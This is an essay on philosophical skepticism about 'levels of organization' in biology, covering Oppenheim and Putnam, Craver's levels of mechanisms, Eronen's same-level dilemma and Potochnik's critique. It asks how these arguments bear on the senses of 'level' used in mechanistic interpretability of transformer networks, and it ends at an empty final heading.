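# Levels Skepticism in the Philosophy of Biology and Its Application to Neural Network Interpretation

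## What does "level" mean in biology and in the study of neural networks?

Levels skepticism is the view, held by several philosophers of science, that "level of organization" is a confused notion, or at least one that science could do without. A level of organization is a layer in a hierarchy in which the things at one level make up the things at the next level up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists the typical levels: atom, molecule, cell, tissue, organ, organism, group, population, community, ecosystem, landscape, biosphere. Introductory textbooks present this hierarchy and research articles rely on it, usually with no explanation of what makes something a level.

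People who study artificial neural networks also talk about levels. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths are learned from data rather than set by a programmer.) Their papers refer to a "neuron level", "high-level" information in certain layers, an "algorithmic level" and "low-level" causal models. If the notion is confused in biology, these researchers may have inherited the confusion, or they may have borrowed only the word. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what "level" means in each field.

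### Strata of composition

The notion of levels took its modern form among the organicists, a loose group of biologists and philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century that included Joseph Woodger, Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Joseph Needham. They wanted a position between the mechanists, who held that living things were nothing more than physics and chemistry, and the neovitalists, who invoked non-physical forces. They appealed instead to the organization of living things, which they described in terms of levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Woodger's 1929 argument that an organism with homogeneous parts would have one level of organization, while an organism whose parts are themselves organized systems of smaller parts would have two, and so on.

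Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam drew up the list of levels that philosophers argue about most, and they did so for a different purpose. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), they asked whether all the sciences might one day reduce to a single one, and by what route. They proposed micro-reduction. One branch of science micro-reduces a second when its theories explain every observation that the second explains, at least as systematically, and the objects of the second break down into parts that the first studies. A science of cells would micro-reduce the science of multicellular organisms if it explained everything that the science of organisms explains, since organisms break down into cells.

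Oppenheim and Putnam set out six levels to mark the steps along this route: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things, and social groups. They required any such list to have several levels, but finitely many, and a single lowest one. Everything above the lowest level must break down into things that belong to the next level down. Nothing may have a part on a higher level than its own. The divisions must also be natural by the standards of current science.

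The requirement that everything be made up of things from the next level down makes the levels a hierarchy rather than just a list. It also lets us chain reductions together. If psychology reduces to the behaviour of neurons, the behaviour of neurons to biochemistry, and the behaviour of large molecules to atomic physics, nobody has to derive a person's behaviour from atomic physics in one step.

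Oppenheim and Putnam saw that some things fit their levels badly. A man in a phone booth is an aggregate of a level-5 thing (the man) and a level-3 thing (the booth), and on a strict notion of "whole" the aggregate has no level. They thought this was harmless because a complete psychology and a complete physical chemistry would together explain what happens in the booth. Philosophers now call the scheme the "layer cake", with a science for every layer, and critics have since found cases that are harder to dismiss.

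### Levels of mechanisms

In the philosophy of neuroscience, a more modest notion has become standard. Carl Craver in 2007 and William Bechtel in 2008 each proposed to speak only of levels of mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts that interact and together do something that none of them can do alone. A heap of sand is hardly a mechanism, because its mass is just the sum of the masses of its grains, and stirring it changes nothing. Rearranging the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, would leave its weight unchanged, but it could no longer process information.

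Craver's *Levels* (2015) states the definition in terms of activities. Let S be a mechanism and ψ-ing what it does, and let X be one of its parts and φ-ing what X does. The part's activity, φ-ing, then ranks below the mechanism's activity, ψ-ing, exactly when it is one of the components of that activity. A component is a part, in space or time, that also contributes to what the whole does. For example, the muscles of a pool player's arm are components of the team's victory because they contribute to the winning shot. The player's hair is also part of the player, who is part of the team, but it is not a component of the victory because it adds nothing to the shot.

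The standard example is spatial memory, and it has four levels:

1. A rodent learns to find its way through a maze.
2. The hippocampus forms a map of the maze, which is one component of that learning.
3. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, grow stronger after repeated stimulation (neuroscientists speak of long-term potentiation). This helps to explain how the map forms.
4. NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse, open and so contribute to the strengthening.

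Craver's hierarchy starts from one thing the animal does and runs down through the parts that contribute to it. The circulatory system has its own hierarchy, with as many levels as its physiology turns out to need, and the levels of the two don't correspond. So there is no answer to whether the hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than the filtering units of a kidney, and Craver thinks there should be none. This departs sharply from the layer cake. The 1958 scheme puts every cell on level 4, wherever it lives, whereas on Craver's definition a particular cell is below the particular hippocampal activity it contributes to and has no level relative to the kidney.

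Craver does not offer this as the one true meaning of the word. He thinks that "level" has many legitimate uses, with loose connections between them at best, and that there can be no single verdict on all of them. To keep them apart he puts three questions to any use of the word:

- What kinds of item does it sort? (He calls this the relata question.)
- What puts two items at different levels? (The relations question.)
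- What puts two items at the same level? (The placement question.)

A same-level criterion is a rule that answers the placement question. Oppenheim and Putnam place each thing at its "proper" level, the highest of the six to which it belongs, so all cells go together and all molecules go together. Levels of mechanisms have only a partial criterion. Two activities can share a level only if both are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. Craver grants that sameness of level then has no significance. He and the critics disagree about whether something without a same-level criterion should be called a "level".

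### What a transformer consists of

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. In the attention block, several attention heads bring information from other tokens to the current one, and each head has its own learned rule for which tokens count. In the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, many neurons each compute one number from the token's vector, and those numbers determine the block's output. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Because all blocks add to the same sum, a head in an early layer can directly affect any later layer. After the last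 layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to work that described networks as compositions of features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a vertical edge in a picture or the positive tone of a review. Early studies of image classifiers suggested that single neurons might encode features, but many researchers now think that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space and so involves many neurons at once (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out a particular task.

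To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers intervene: they change what the part puts out during a run and see what happens to the answer. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, used GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and sentences such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19". The model ought to favour completions above 50. They also ran a corrupted version with 1901 as the starting year, where that preference has no point. Each part of the network then receives a mask *m* between 0 and 1 and puts out a blend of its activations *h* from the two runs:

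*h* = *m* · *h*(clean) + (1 − *m*) · *h*(corrupted)

An optimization procedure drives as many masks as it can to 0 while keeping the model's behaviour on the task close to the original. The parts whose masks stay at 1 are the circuit.

### Five senses of "level" in interpretability

Papers on neural networks from 2025 and 2026 use "level" in at least five senses. They answer the three questions differently.

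| Sense | What it sorts | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of parts | Units of the network | It is larger | Similar size |
| Nesting of mechanisms | Activities of mechanisms and of their components | The lower activity is a component in it | No full answer |
| Order of processing | Layers, or the information found in them | It comes later | Equal depth in the network |
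| Marr's levels of analysis | Accounts of one system | The lower account describes what realizes it | They answer the same kind of question |
| Degree of abstraction | Descriptions of one system | It leaves out more detail | They leave out equally much, if anyone can measure that |

**Size of parts.** The masks that Haider and colleagues use cover "multiple levels of granularity, from entire blocks to individual neurons". Level here means the size of the unit that the experimenter switches on or off, and the choice affects the result. On the task with the years, the procedure discarded half of the MLP blocks but 91 percent of the neurons in the first of the two sets in each MLP block, and the model still got 99 percent of the cases right. Since discarding a block discards its neurons, the procedure must also have discarded about four in five of those neurons in the surviving blocks. A search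 limited to whole blocks would have kept them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for similar searches, has a setting called "level" that chooses between whole components and single neurons.

In these examples the smaller units also lie inside the larger ones, so size and composition are easy to confuse. But the "neuron level" includes neurons from every block in the network, whether or not they share a task, because they are all units of the same small size. Levels of mechanisms provide no comparable criterion for deciding whether two things are at the same level.

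**Nesting of mechanisms.** Williams and colleagues take this sense of "level" directly from Craver. They object to the hope, common in interpretability, of finding the one correct way to divide a network into parts. In neuroscience, they point out, one explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other; "there are simply different levels of mechanisms". The same idea could apply to a transformer circuit that completes "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. One head in the circuit might contribute by registering that Kristi's name has appeared twice. An explanation of how the head does this would be one level down.

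*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an introduction to the field, borrows its definition of a mechanism from Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen: a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization.

**Order of processing.** "Lower" and "higher" very often mean only earlier and later layers. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) describes transformers as hierarchical, with lower layers handling syntax, middle layers handling meaning, and final layers handling the output the task requires. It also uses relative depth as the criterion for whether layers in different models are at the same level. Layer 24 of a 32-layer model corresponds to layer 60 of an 80-layer model because both are three quarters of the way up.

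Neuroscientists have long described the brain this way. In the textbook account of vision, cells in the first visual area respond to the orientation of edges, later areas combine this information into shapes and patterns of motion, and cells further on respond to hands or faces. Researchers later found something similar in deep networks for image recognition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

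The layers of a transformer are not related by composition, since nothing in layer 3 is made up of things in layer 2. Craver makes the same point about the brain. Levels of processing relate units as upstream and downstream, whereas a component is neither earlier nor later than the mechanism it belongs to.

A second mistake is to assume, without argument, how different senses of "level" are related. Neuroscientists have already made a similar mistake with "hierarchy". Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, found that the term now covers two logically distinct ideas. In the traditional sense, a brain area ranks higher the more abstract the information it represents. In a newer sense, taken from the mathematics of networks, it ranks higher the more central it is, meaning the more it connects to other areas and distributes information among them.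 Some neuroscientists think the two ideas support each other and others think they conflict, generally without arguing for either view.

Later layers of a transformer sometimes hold information that is no more abstract than that in earlier layers. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports on a transformer trained on artificial data with a known hidden structure. The most deeply hidden information appeared in the middle of the network, and the second half refined the prediction. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) compared 24 speech-recognition models. In the 17 transformers, information about a speech sound's identity, its duration and the speaker's accent peaked close together, at about half depth. In the 7 Conformers, a related design, information about the sound's identity peaked in the first quarter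 of the network, and information about its duration peaked at about 70 percent depth. Because the same kinds of information came in a different order in the two designs, a layer's depth alone does not show how abstract its contents are.

The brain's ordering does not carry over neatly to neural networks either. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested whether successive layers match successively higher regions of the cortex, and found limited evidence that they do.

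**Marr's levels of analysis.** *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) sorts research on language models by the scheme of the neuroscientist David Marr, who asked of any information-processing system what problem it solves, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. Next-token prediction falls under the first question, and interventions on activations fall under the third. On Craver's reading, these are levels of realization. The system runs its algorithm by virtue of its hardware, and it computes what it does by virtue of running that algorithm in the right setting. All three accounts describe the same whole system, so the levels are not related as part to whole.

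**Degree of abstraction.** In this sense, a description's level depends on how much detail it leaves out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a dispute over whether networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) arrive at the same solution. The paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons made "without distinguishing between different levels of abstraction". The networks differ in their circuits but share one algorithm when described more abstractly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the vocabulary more strictly. It calls one causal model "high-level" and another "low-level" when the first is a causal abstraction of the second, meaning that interventions on the two match under a fixed translation.

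The paper on modular addition, like many others, uses Marr's levels to explain its own, which are degrees of abstraction. The two senses of "level" are close but not the same. Marr has three levels because he asks three kinds of question, whereas degrees of abstraction have no fixed number. Two descriptions can both answer his question about the algorithm even if one is far more detailed than the other.

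A single neuron in the MLP block of a transformer's last layer is at the bottom by size but at the top by order of processing. Whether it is at a lower mechanistic level than a circuit's activity depends on whether what it does contributes to that activity. Neither Marr's levels nor degrees of abstraction give the neuron a position, because they sort accounts and descriptions, and a neuron can be described in many ways. Critics of levels in the philosophy of biology object to the idea that all of nature is divided into levels of composition, so their argument may not apply to all five of these senses of "level".

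## Why do critics say that levels of organization are confused?

The critics accept that things have parts, but they deny that parts and wholes fall into layers that run across nature, where everything has a level and we can compare the levels of any two things. *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (Potochnik and McGill 2012) gives several arguments against such layers. Angela Potochnik, a philosopher of science, and Brian McGill, an ecologist, took most of their examples from ecology, where nearly all textbooks use levels to arrange their material. They think the idea of layers encourages people to draw conclusions that don't follow from the fact that wholes have parts.

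### Wholes with parts from several levels

Layers form only if wholes of one kind always consist of parts of the next kind down, as Oppenheim and Putnam required. Molecules must consist of atoms, for example, and communities of populations. Potochnik and McGill say that composition may be universal, meaning that every whole has parts, but that layers also require it to be uniform in this way.

The biologist Burton Guttman argued in 1976 that composition isn't uniform, and Potochnik and McGill reuse his examples. A tissue contains cells, but also large molecules that hold them together. An ecosystem contains populations, but single molecules of food waste matter to it too. Even a polymer, a long molecule built from repeated smaller ones, can contain individual ions. The tissue example alone undermines the 1958 list, which breaks a multicellular animal down into cells and leaves out the material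 between them.

Organisms also cause trouble for levels because they are not all built alike. A human body has organ systems as parts, but also blood cells that carry oxygen more or less on their own. A single-celled organism has no cells as parts, only the structures inside its one cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two organisms, a blue whale, which consists of organs, tissues and cells, and a yeast cell, which consists of a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy). The whale's gut bacteria are both parts of the whale and organisms themselves.

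Potochnik and McGill conclude that levels of organization are neither discrete nor universal. They are not discrete because a thing at level *n* need not consist of all and only things from level *n* − 1, and not universal because things at level *n* don't all have parts from the same lower levels.

One possible repair gives everything a level but gives up the idea that things of one kind share a level, which is what textbooks use levels for. It puts each thing one level above its highest-level part. A tissue would then be one level above cells, whatever else it contained. But whales and yeast would be on different levels, so there would be no single "level of organisms."

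This argument has two premises. The first, about the system under study, is that some wholes have parts from different layers, or that wholes of one kind can be made of different kinds of parts. Anyone can check this for any system that has parts. The second, about the definition of levels, is that they are layers in which each kind of thing has one place and gets all its parts from the layer below. Not everyone who speaks of levels means this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Potochnik's idea of levels seems to presume this "layer cake" view, which has few defenders today. The argument doesn't apply to Craver's levels of mechanisms, since he never claimed that all tissues or all organisms belong to the same level.

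### Properties that depend on a mixture of things

Another idea behind the layers is that the properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, so the whole can't change unless some part changes. Philosophers call this supervenience. Potochnik and McGill don't dispute it, but they argue that it doesn't support layers, because the things a property depends on need not all come from one level.

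Some critics use camouflage as an example. Many animals hide with pigmented cells, others with the shape of their bodies, and others by covering themselves with material from their surroundings. Philosophers call this multiple realization, because what makes it true that an animal is camouflaged differs from case to case. If we know only that an animal is camouflaged, we therefore know little about what camouflages it, or even at which level to look.

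Even a single instance of a property can depend on very different kinds of things. For example, a fish can be camouflaged as a fallen leaf on a stream bed partly because of its shape, its colours and the fact that it lies on its side. But the camouflage also depends on the stream having leaf litter of the right size and colour, and on the fish's predators living in the water and hunting by sight during the day. Potochnik calls this complex realization. No science studies this collection of parts of the fish, parts of its environment and features of other animals as a level.

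One could reply that camouflage is a property of a larger system made up of the fish, the stream and the predators, so everything on the list is part of the whole that has the property. That seems a fair correction, but it doesn't restore the layers, because the parts of this system range from pigment cells to populations. To apply the argument elsewhere, we need a property that depends on a similar mixture of things, preferably including some outside whatever has the property.

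### Causes, speeds and evidence

A common view of causation also relies on levels. It holds that whatever happens at one level happens through processes at the level below. Potochnik and McGill object that organisms affect one another through things at several different levels. An organism can release a pheromone, which is a molecule; produce offspring by means of a gamete, which is a cell; or eat another organism, which takes most of its body. Causes also connect things at very different levels. Waste molecules affect whole ecosystems, and ecologists increasingly explain which species live in a place by migration from a much larger region around it.

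Potochnik and McGill acknowledge that this argument assumes that large things such as populations cause things. A philosopher who thinks that only particles are causes would not accept the examples as they stand.

Many ecologists have also held that change is slower at higher levels. Yet a large population can die out suddenly, while a new complex of genes can take thousands of generations to evolve. The comparison is a little unfair because extinction and evolution are different kinds of change, but that difference is close to Potochnik and McGill's point that the kind of change is a better guide to its speed than the size of the thing that changes. In later work, Potochnik accepts that part of the idea is right. When the steps inside a mechanism directly make up what the mechanism does, each step has to be quicker than the whole activity. This does not apply to the other changes that the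 same parts undergo.

The belief that lower-level theories are more trustworthy is harder to pin down, because people seldom defend it in print. When McGill presented his work in macroecology (the study of ecological patterns over very large areas) at a seminar, a prominent ecologist told him that work not based in population processes was not science. The reasoning seems to be that parts determine wholes, so a theory of the parts must be more secure and should be preferred if it conflicts with a theory of the whole.

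Potochnik and McGill reject the middle step. We can't infer how well evidence supports a theory from the fact that the parts determine the properties of the whole. We have to examine the evidence. Competition between species helps produce the patterns that macroecologists study, but models of physiology generally leave it out. Models in population genetics need a number for how strongly natural selection favours a gene variant. Researchers usually get it by measuring one component of success, such as how many offspring an animal raises to weaning. Models of the animal's visible traits can usually draw on ecological information instead. So the genetic model can rest on less evidence, even though it sounds more fundamental. Likewise, everything may be made of physical stuff even if no theory in physics is useful to sociology.

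This objection requires the fewest assumptions of all. It needs only a theory about the parts of something, a theory about the whole, and separate evidence for each, so it would hold even if nature were neatly divided into layers.

### Eronen's same-level dilemma

Levels of mechanisms were meant to avoid the problems of the layer cake. The philosopher Markus Eronen calls them the most plausible account of levels available, but argues that they fail too. *No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen 2013) gives the argument briefly, and *Levels of Organization* (Eronen 2015) develops it into a dilemma about when two things are at the same level.

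The dilemma turns on what counts as a component. Craver's test in his 2007 book was mutual manipulability, and Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, break it down into three conditions. Take a mechanism S that does ψ, and an item X that does φ. To establish that X's φ-ing is a component in S's ψ-ing, it is enough that:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
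3. Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Eronen's example is phototransduction, the process by which the retina turns light into electrical signals. The retina's light-sensitive cells are rods and cones. A rod passes the test for being a component of the retinal mechanism, because changing the voltage across its membrane changes how the retina responds, and shining light on the retina changes how the rod behaves. But a sodium channel, one of the pores that let sodium ions through the rod's membrane, passes too. Blocking the channel changes how the retina responds, and shining light on the retina changes what the channel does. So the channel is a component of the whole retinal mechanism as well as of the rod.

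Under Craver's partial rule, two items share a level only if both are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. Eronen treats this condition as sufficient, partly because a later passage in Craver's book suggests this reading and partly because the rule would otherwise never put any two items at the same level. Let M be the retinal mechanism, C1 a rod, C2 a cone and S1 a sodium channel in the rod.

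1. C1 and C2 are components of M, and neither is a component of the other. So C1 and C2 are at the same level.
2. S1 is also a component of M. It is not a component of C2, and C2 is not a component of it. So S1 and C2 are at the same level.
3. If S1 is level with C2, and C2 is level with C1, then S1 is level with C1. (This assumes that being at the same level is transitive, as being the same height is.)
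4. But S1 is a component of C1, so it is at a lower level than C1.

The last two lines contradict each other. Giving up transitivity removes the contradiction but doesn't help much, because the cone is still level with the rod, with each channel in the rod, and with each working part of those channels, so nearly everything in the retina ends up level with nearly everything else.

The same problem arises in systems other than eyes. In any part-whole ordering, the relation "neither is a component of the other" is transitive only if the ordering already falls into layers. Transitivity fails whenever a mechanism has two components side by side and one of them contains a working part that the other lacks. A diagram of what contains what is enough to check this for any system, and the relation will be transitive in few mechanisms complicated enough to need explaining.

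#### Does the dilemma depend on mutual manipulability?

Mutual manipulability is also in dispute. Craver required the experiments to be ideal interventions, which change one thing directly and affect others only through it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) restate an objection to this in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A whole can't change unless some of its parts change, so whatever alters the whole must also alter some parts directly. If, as is usually assumed, a whole's activity is neither caused by its parts nor identical to them, then no one can perform an ideal intervention on the whole, and nothing strictly meets the third condition.

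Craver and colleagues responded by revising the test. The experimenter starts the mechanism in the normal way and checks that the suspected component becomes active. The experimenter also blocks and stimulates the component and looks for effects on the mechanism's output. On this view, a component is whatever lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns the relation between a mechanism and its components into ordinary causation, and that the new test can identify components but never rule anything out.

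The outcome of that dispute is unlikely to rescue the same-level rule. Eronen points out that other tests for components also count the components of components. The revised test seems to do the same, since a channel in a rod cell lies between the light and the retina's signal, just as the rod cell does.

#### Counting only direct components

The contradiction disappears if the rule covers only direct components, which Eronen thinks is closer to what Craver and Bechtel intended. A direct component of a mechanism is one that is not a component of any other component of that mechanism. The rod is a direct component of the retinal mechanism, but the sodium channel is not, because it is a component of the rod. The channel is a direct component of the mechanism inside the rod. Under the restricted rule, two things are at the same level exactly when they are direct components of the same mechanism,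 so the rod is at the same level as the cone, and the channel is at the same level as neither.

On the strong reading, a sodium channel in a rod also can't be at the same level as one in a cone, because they are direct components of different cells. Yet according to Eronen, rods and cones contain exactly the same kinds of sodium channel, and these do the same job in each cell and contribute to the same overall process. The argument would hold even if physiologists found differences between the channels in rods and those in cones, because on this reading channels in two neighbouring rods can't share a level either.

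The table gives the verdicts of both readings on a few pairs from the retina.

| Pair | Weak reading (any component counts) | Strong reading (only direct components count) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rod and a cone | Same level | Same level |
| A cone and a sodium channel in a rod | Same level | Never the same level |
| A channel in a rod and a channel in a cone | Same level | Never the same level |
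| A rod and a channel in that rod | Different by the rule, same by transitivity | Different levels |
| A rod's outer segment and a loose sodium ion in that rod | Same level | Same level |

The outer segment in the last row is the large section of a rod that captures light. A sodium ion drifting in the cell takes part in the rod's mechanism but doesn't belong to any larger component, so it counts as a direct component, as the outer segment does. Eronen puts their difference in scale at a factor of ten million or more. The strong reading therefore groups things that have almost nothing in common, while also separating things that are alike.

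On the strong reading, things that act on each other may also fail to share a level. A rod signals the next cell in line, a bipolar cell, by releasing glutamate from small sacs called vesicles. The glutamate then attaches to binding sites on the bipolar cell's receptors. Glutamate is a component of the vesicle and the binding site is a component of the receptor, so on this reading they share no level.

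This is a problem for Craver and Bechtel's 2007 claim that causes act only within a level. Craver and colleagues later explained that the claim rests on the principle that a cause must be distinct from its effect. A nerve impulse can't cause its own rising phase, for example, because the rising phase is part of the impulse. Eronen agrees with the principle. But it rules out causation only between a mechanism and its own components, not between different levels in general. It doesn't rule out causation between glutamate and the binding site, because neither is part of the other.

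The strong reading also conflicts with Craver's own example of spatial memory, which puts the NMDA receptors together at the bottom level. Receptors in different kinds of neuron are parts of different components, so each branch of the hierarchy has its own molecular level rather than sharing a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting levels as small islands rather than layers that span the mechanism.

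The dilemma assumes that composition alone fixes the levels. If size or something else also counts, the rod and the channel might be kept apart on other grounds. The dilemma also assumes that a theory of levels must explain when things are at the same level. Craver has since given this up, and without it he doesn't have to choose between the two readings. Eronen replies that if things can only be at different levels, the word "level" no longer means what anyone else means by it. The strong reading also seems wrong only to someone who expects things of the same type, or things that interact, to share a level. That is an expectation about how to use a word, even if nearly everyone has it. If Eronen is right, "level" in Craver's sense is just another name for composition, and anyone who uses it that way isn't entitled to assume anything more.

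### How often neuroscientists mention levels

Craver and Bechtel claimed that levels of mechanisms are ubiquitous in the biological sciences. Eronen tested the claim by searching the full text of *The Journal of Neuroscience* from January 2004 to January 2014. Of roughly 16,500 articles, 572 (under 3.5 percent) contained the phrase "cellular level", 269 contained "molecular level", and 212 contained "behavioral level". He also found no mention of levels in two well-known reviews of research on memory and on the strengthening of synapses, which is Craver's central topic.

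A phrase count of this kind can't show very much. It misses variants such as "at the level of single cells" and "the synaptic level", as well as writers who think in terms of levels throughout but never use the word. Someone writing about what a drug does to one receptor, for example, has little reason to name the level.

The hits also need sorting by how they use the word "level", and this supports Eronen's case. He quotes a standard neuroscience textbook that says nerve cells vary greatly "at the molecular level". The passage is about molecules throughout the nervous system, so the phrase can't refer to a level within any one mechanism. If many of the 572 articles use the phrase this way, levels of mechanisms are even rarer.

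The search also covered only one journal in one field. Eronen allows that talk of levels may be more common in ecology, systems biology and the study of proteins, and Potochnik and McGill found it in nearly every ecology textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is also prominent in cutting-edge research articles, but gives no count. The search casts some doubt on the claim that talk of levels is "ubiquitous", at least in neuroscience. It doesn't show whether the notion is confused, because how often a term is used doesn't determine how clear it is. The same-level dilemma would be just as strong if every article in the journal had mentioned levels, and Eronen himself says that the search is not a knock-down argument.

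### Six orderings that do not line up

Scientists and philosophers have used at least six different relations to say what is higher than what: composition, spatial scale, temporal scale, membership in a mechanism, realization and abstraction. *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (Potochnik, 2021) argues that these relations overlap only partly and haphazardly. If that is right, the ranking can depend on which relation a speaker has in mind.

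A part is never bigger than the whole it belongs to, but composition and size are otherwise only loosely related. Parts of the same whole can differ enormously in size, as an elephant and a particle of waste do within one ecosystem. Things of the same size can also belong to very different wholes, since a sodium ion can be part of an elephant or of a simple salt solution.

Larger things also do not always change more slowly than smaller ones. A soldered joint in an old water pipe deforms very slowly under strain, but when enough joints have weakened, the whole distribution system can fail in a moment.

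Mechanisms follow none of these orderings exactly. A part of something isn't always a working part of its mechanism, and the same item can work in several mechanisms at once. Realization follows the orderings even less closely. A stack of dollar bills can realize a payment, and so can a movement of electrons, while a fish's camouflage depends partly on things outside the fish. Abstraction concerns how we describe things, and we can describe anything, large or small, in more or less detail.

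Potochnik sets conditions for using "level" to mean just one of the six relations. The chosen relation should let us compare the levels of different things, and the results should at least loosely resemble what people have traditionally said about levels. Those who adopt it must also give up any conclusions that no longer follow.

Defining levels by composition, the obvious choice, works badly. If every part of a whole is one level below it, then a sodium ion and a liver are at the same level, because both are parts of an elephant. The ion's level would also depend on what it is part of, so it could change level by moving somewhere else. If instead wholes at the same level must have the same kinds of parts, then the next level below organisms would have to be cells, because many multicellular organisms have no organs. The level of organs would disappear.

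Potochnik finds that each of the other candidates fails in a similar way. They describe how things nest within a single system or process, but they provide no way to match the levels in one with the levels in another.

Her examples show that the orderings can disagree, but not how often they do. For that she relies on a broader judgement that agreement is not common. Potochnik and McGill had noted that large processes are often slow, and for many purposes an imperfect correlation may be good enough. The argument works best against someone who ranks things by one relation and then draws a conclusion about another, for instance by assuming that a thing is slow, or its description abstract, because the thing is large. To test such an inference in any other system, we can look for pairs of items that the two orderings rank differently. One pair is enough to show that the inference doesn't always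 hold, though it would take many to show that it is unreliable.

Potochnik also accepts that there may be exceptions. The four levels at which biologists describe protein structure, for example, may be clear and apply across different proteins. But she worries that people extend local schemes like this one too far. The political scientist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon emphasized levels that arose in evolution, where single cells came before many-celled organisms. Yet he also counted tissues and organs as levels, which Potochnik says belong to an ordering by how a body develops.

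## What do the critics propose instead of levels?

Philosophers and scientists introduced levels of organization for a purpose, so a critic who rejects them has to say what should serve that purpose instead. Some critics prefer deflation, which keeps the word "level" but only as a label for something better defined, such as composition or scale. Others prefer elimination, which drops the word too. At least one critic, James DiFrisco, is closer to a reformer, because he keeps levels but defines them by how fast things happen.

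### Composition and scale

Eronen first asks what anyone wanted a theory of levels for. He finds four goals in the literature:

1. to provide a framework for reduction and mechanistic explanation
2. to describe how nature is organized
3. to clarify what scientists mean when they mention levels
4. to make sense of downward causation, in which something at a higher level seems to affect something at a lower one

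He argues that composition and scale together achieve all four, so a theory of levels adds nothing. We may still call the direct components of a mechanism a "level", or use the word for a range of sizes, as long as we mean nothing more by it.

Composition alone isn't enough to replace levels. In the retina, a rod's activity can cause a bipolar cell to fire and can also cause the release of glutamate. These effects seem different in kind, and philosophers would usually say that glutamate is at a lower level than a bipolar cell. Composition can't express this difference, because glutamate isn't a component of the bipolar cell. But glutamate is far smaller than a cell and takes part in faster processes, so critics can describe the difference in terms of scale.

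Scale isn't enough either, because we can't work out what a thing is part of from its size. An oxygen molecule is the same size in a steelmaking furnace as in a living cell. To explain how the retina works, we need to know what its components are.

Placing things on a scale requires only a measurable property, such as size, duration or energy. The scale is continuous. People divide it into "the scale of molecules" and "the scale of cells" for convenience, and Eronen draws no conclusions from where they put the divisions.

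Using both notions resolves the puzzles that the retina raised for levels of mechanisms. Sodium channels of similar size can belong to different cells, and direct components of one mechanism can differ enormously in size. These facts conflict only if the word "level" has to cover both relations.

#### How well this meets the four goals

**Reduction.** Philosophers who disagree about reduction can state their positions without levels. Craver thinks that neuroscience has no fundamental level. In Eronen's terms, scientists who explain how the retina responds to light have to refer to the whole eye, its rods and the molecules in the rods that change shape. Bechtel puts more weight on the reductive side of such explanations, that is, on explaining what a whole does by what its components do and how they fit together. When philosophers set formal conditions for reducing one theory to another, they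 require the reducing theory to be more powerful, general or accurate, and they don't mention levels.

According to Eronen, psychology still seems "higher" than neurobiology because psychologists study whole people or brains and relatively slow processes, while neurobiologists mostly study components of brains and faster processes. Physics applies at every scale, so it does not belong at the bottom of a hierarchy. Eronen can therefore order the parts of a given system, but he cannot place all the sciences in a single series, as Oppenheim and Putnam wanted. Potochnik goes further in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels* (2023). She argues that even opponents of reduction should stop sorting explanations into levels, because doing so misrepresents how explanations are related and makes the possible explanations seem fewer than they are.

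**The organization of nature.** Eronen says that nature contains wholes with parts, and things of many sizes, and that levels add nothing to this. The philosopher William Wimsatt had suggested that a graph of how regular and predictable things are against their size would have peaks, and that those peaks would be levels. Eronen replies that he can accept such peaks because they would be facts about scale. But they would also form a pattern that a list of parts and sizes would not show. If the peaks exist, parts and size are the right notions for describing nature, but listing them does not describe it completely.

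**Scientists' usage.** Eronen quotes a neuroscience textbook that says nerve cells vary at the molecular level. He reads this as "at the scale of molecules", without losing any meaning. His case that other uses of "level" can be reworded the same way is weaker, since he relies partly on his phrase count to make the goal seem less important.

**Downward causation.** Craver and Bechtel say that when a whole appears to act on its parts, there is ordinary causation within a level, and the effects on the parts follow from the way the parts make up the whole. Eronen keeps this explanation but states it in terms of composition alone, in line with his objection to their ban on causation between levels. Large things can then affect small ones, provided that neither is part of the other. This is the clearest gain of the four, because it removes that mistaken ban as well as the word "level".

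### Deflation applied to natural selection

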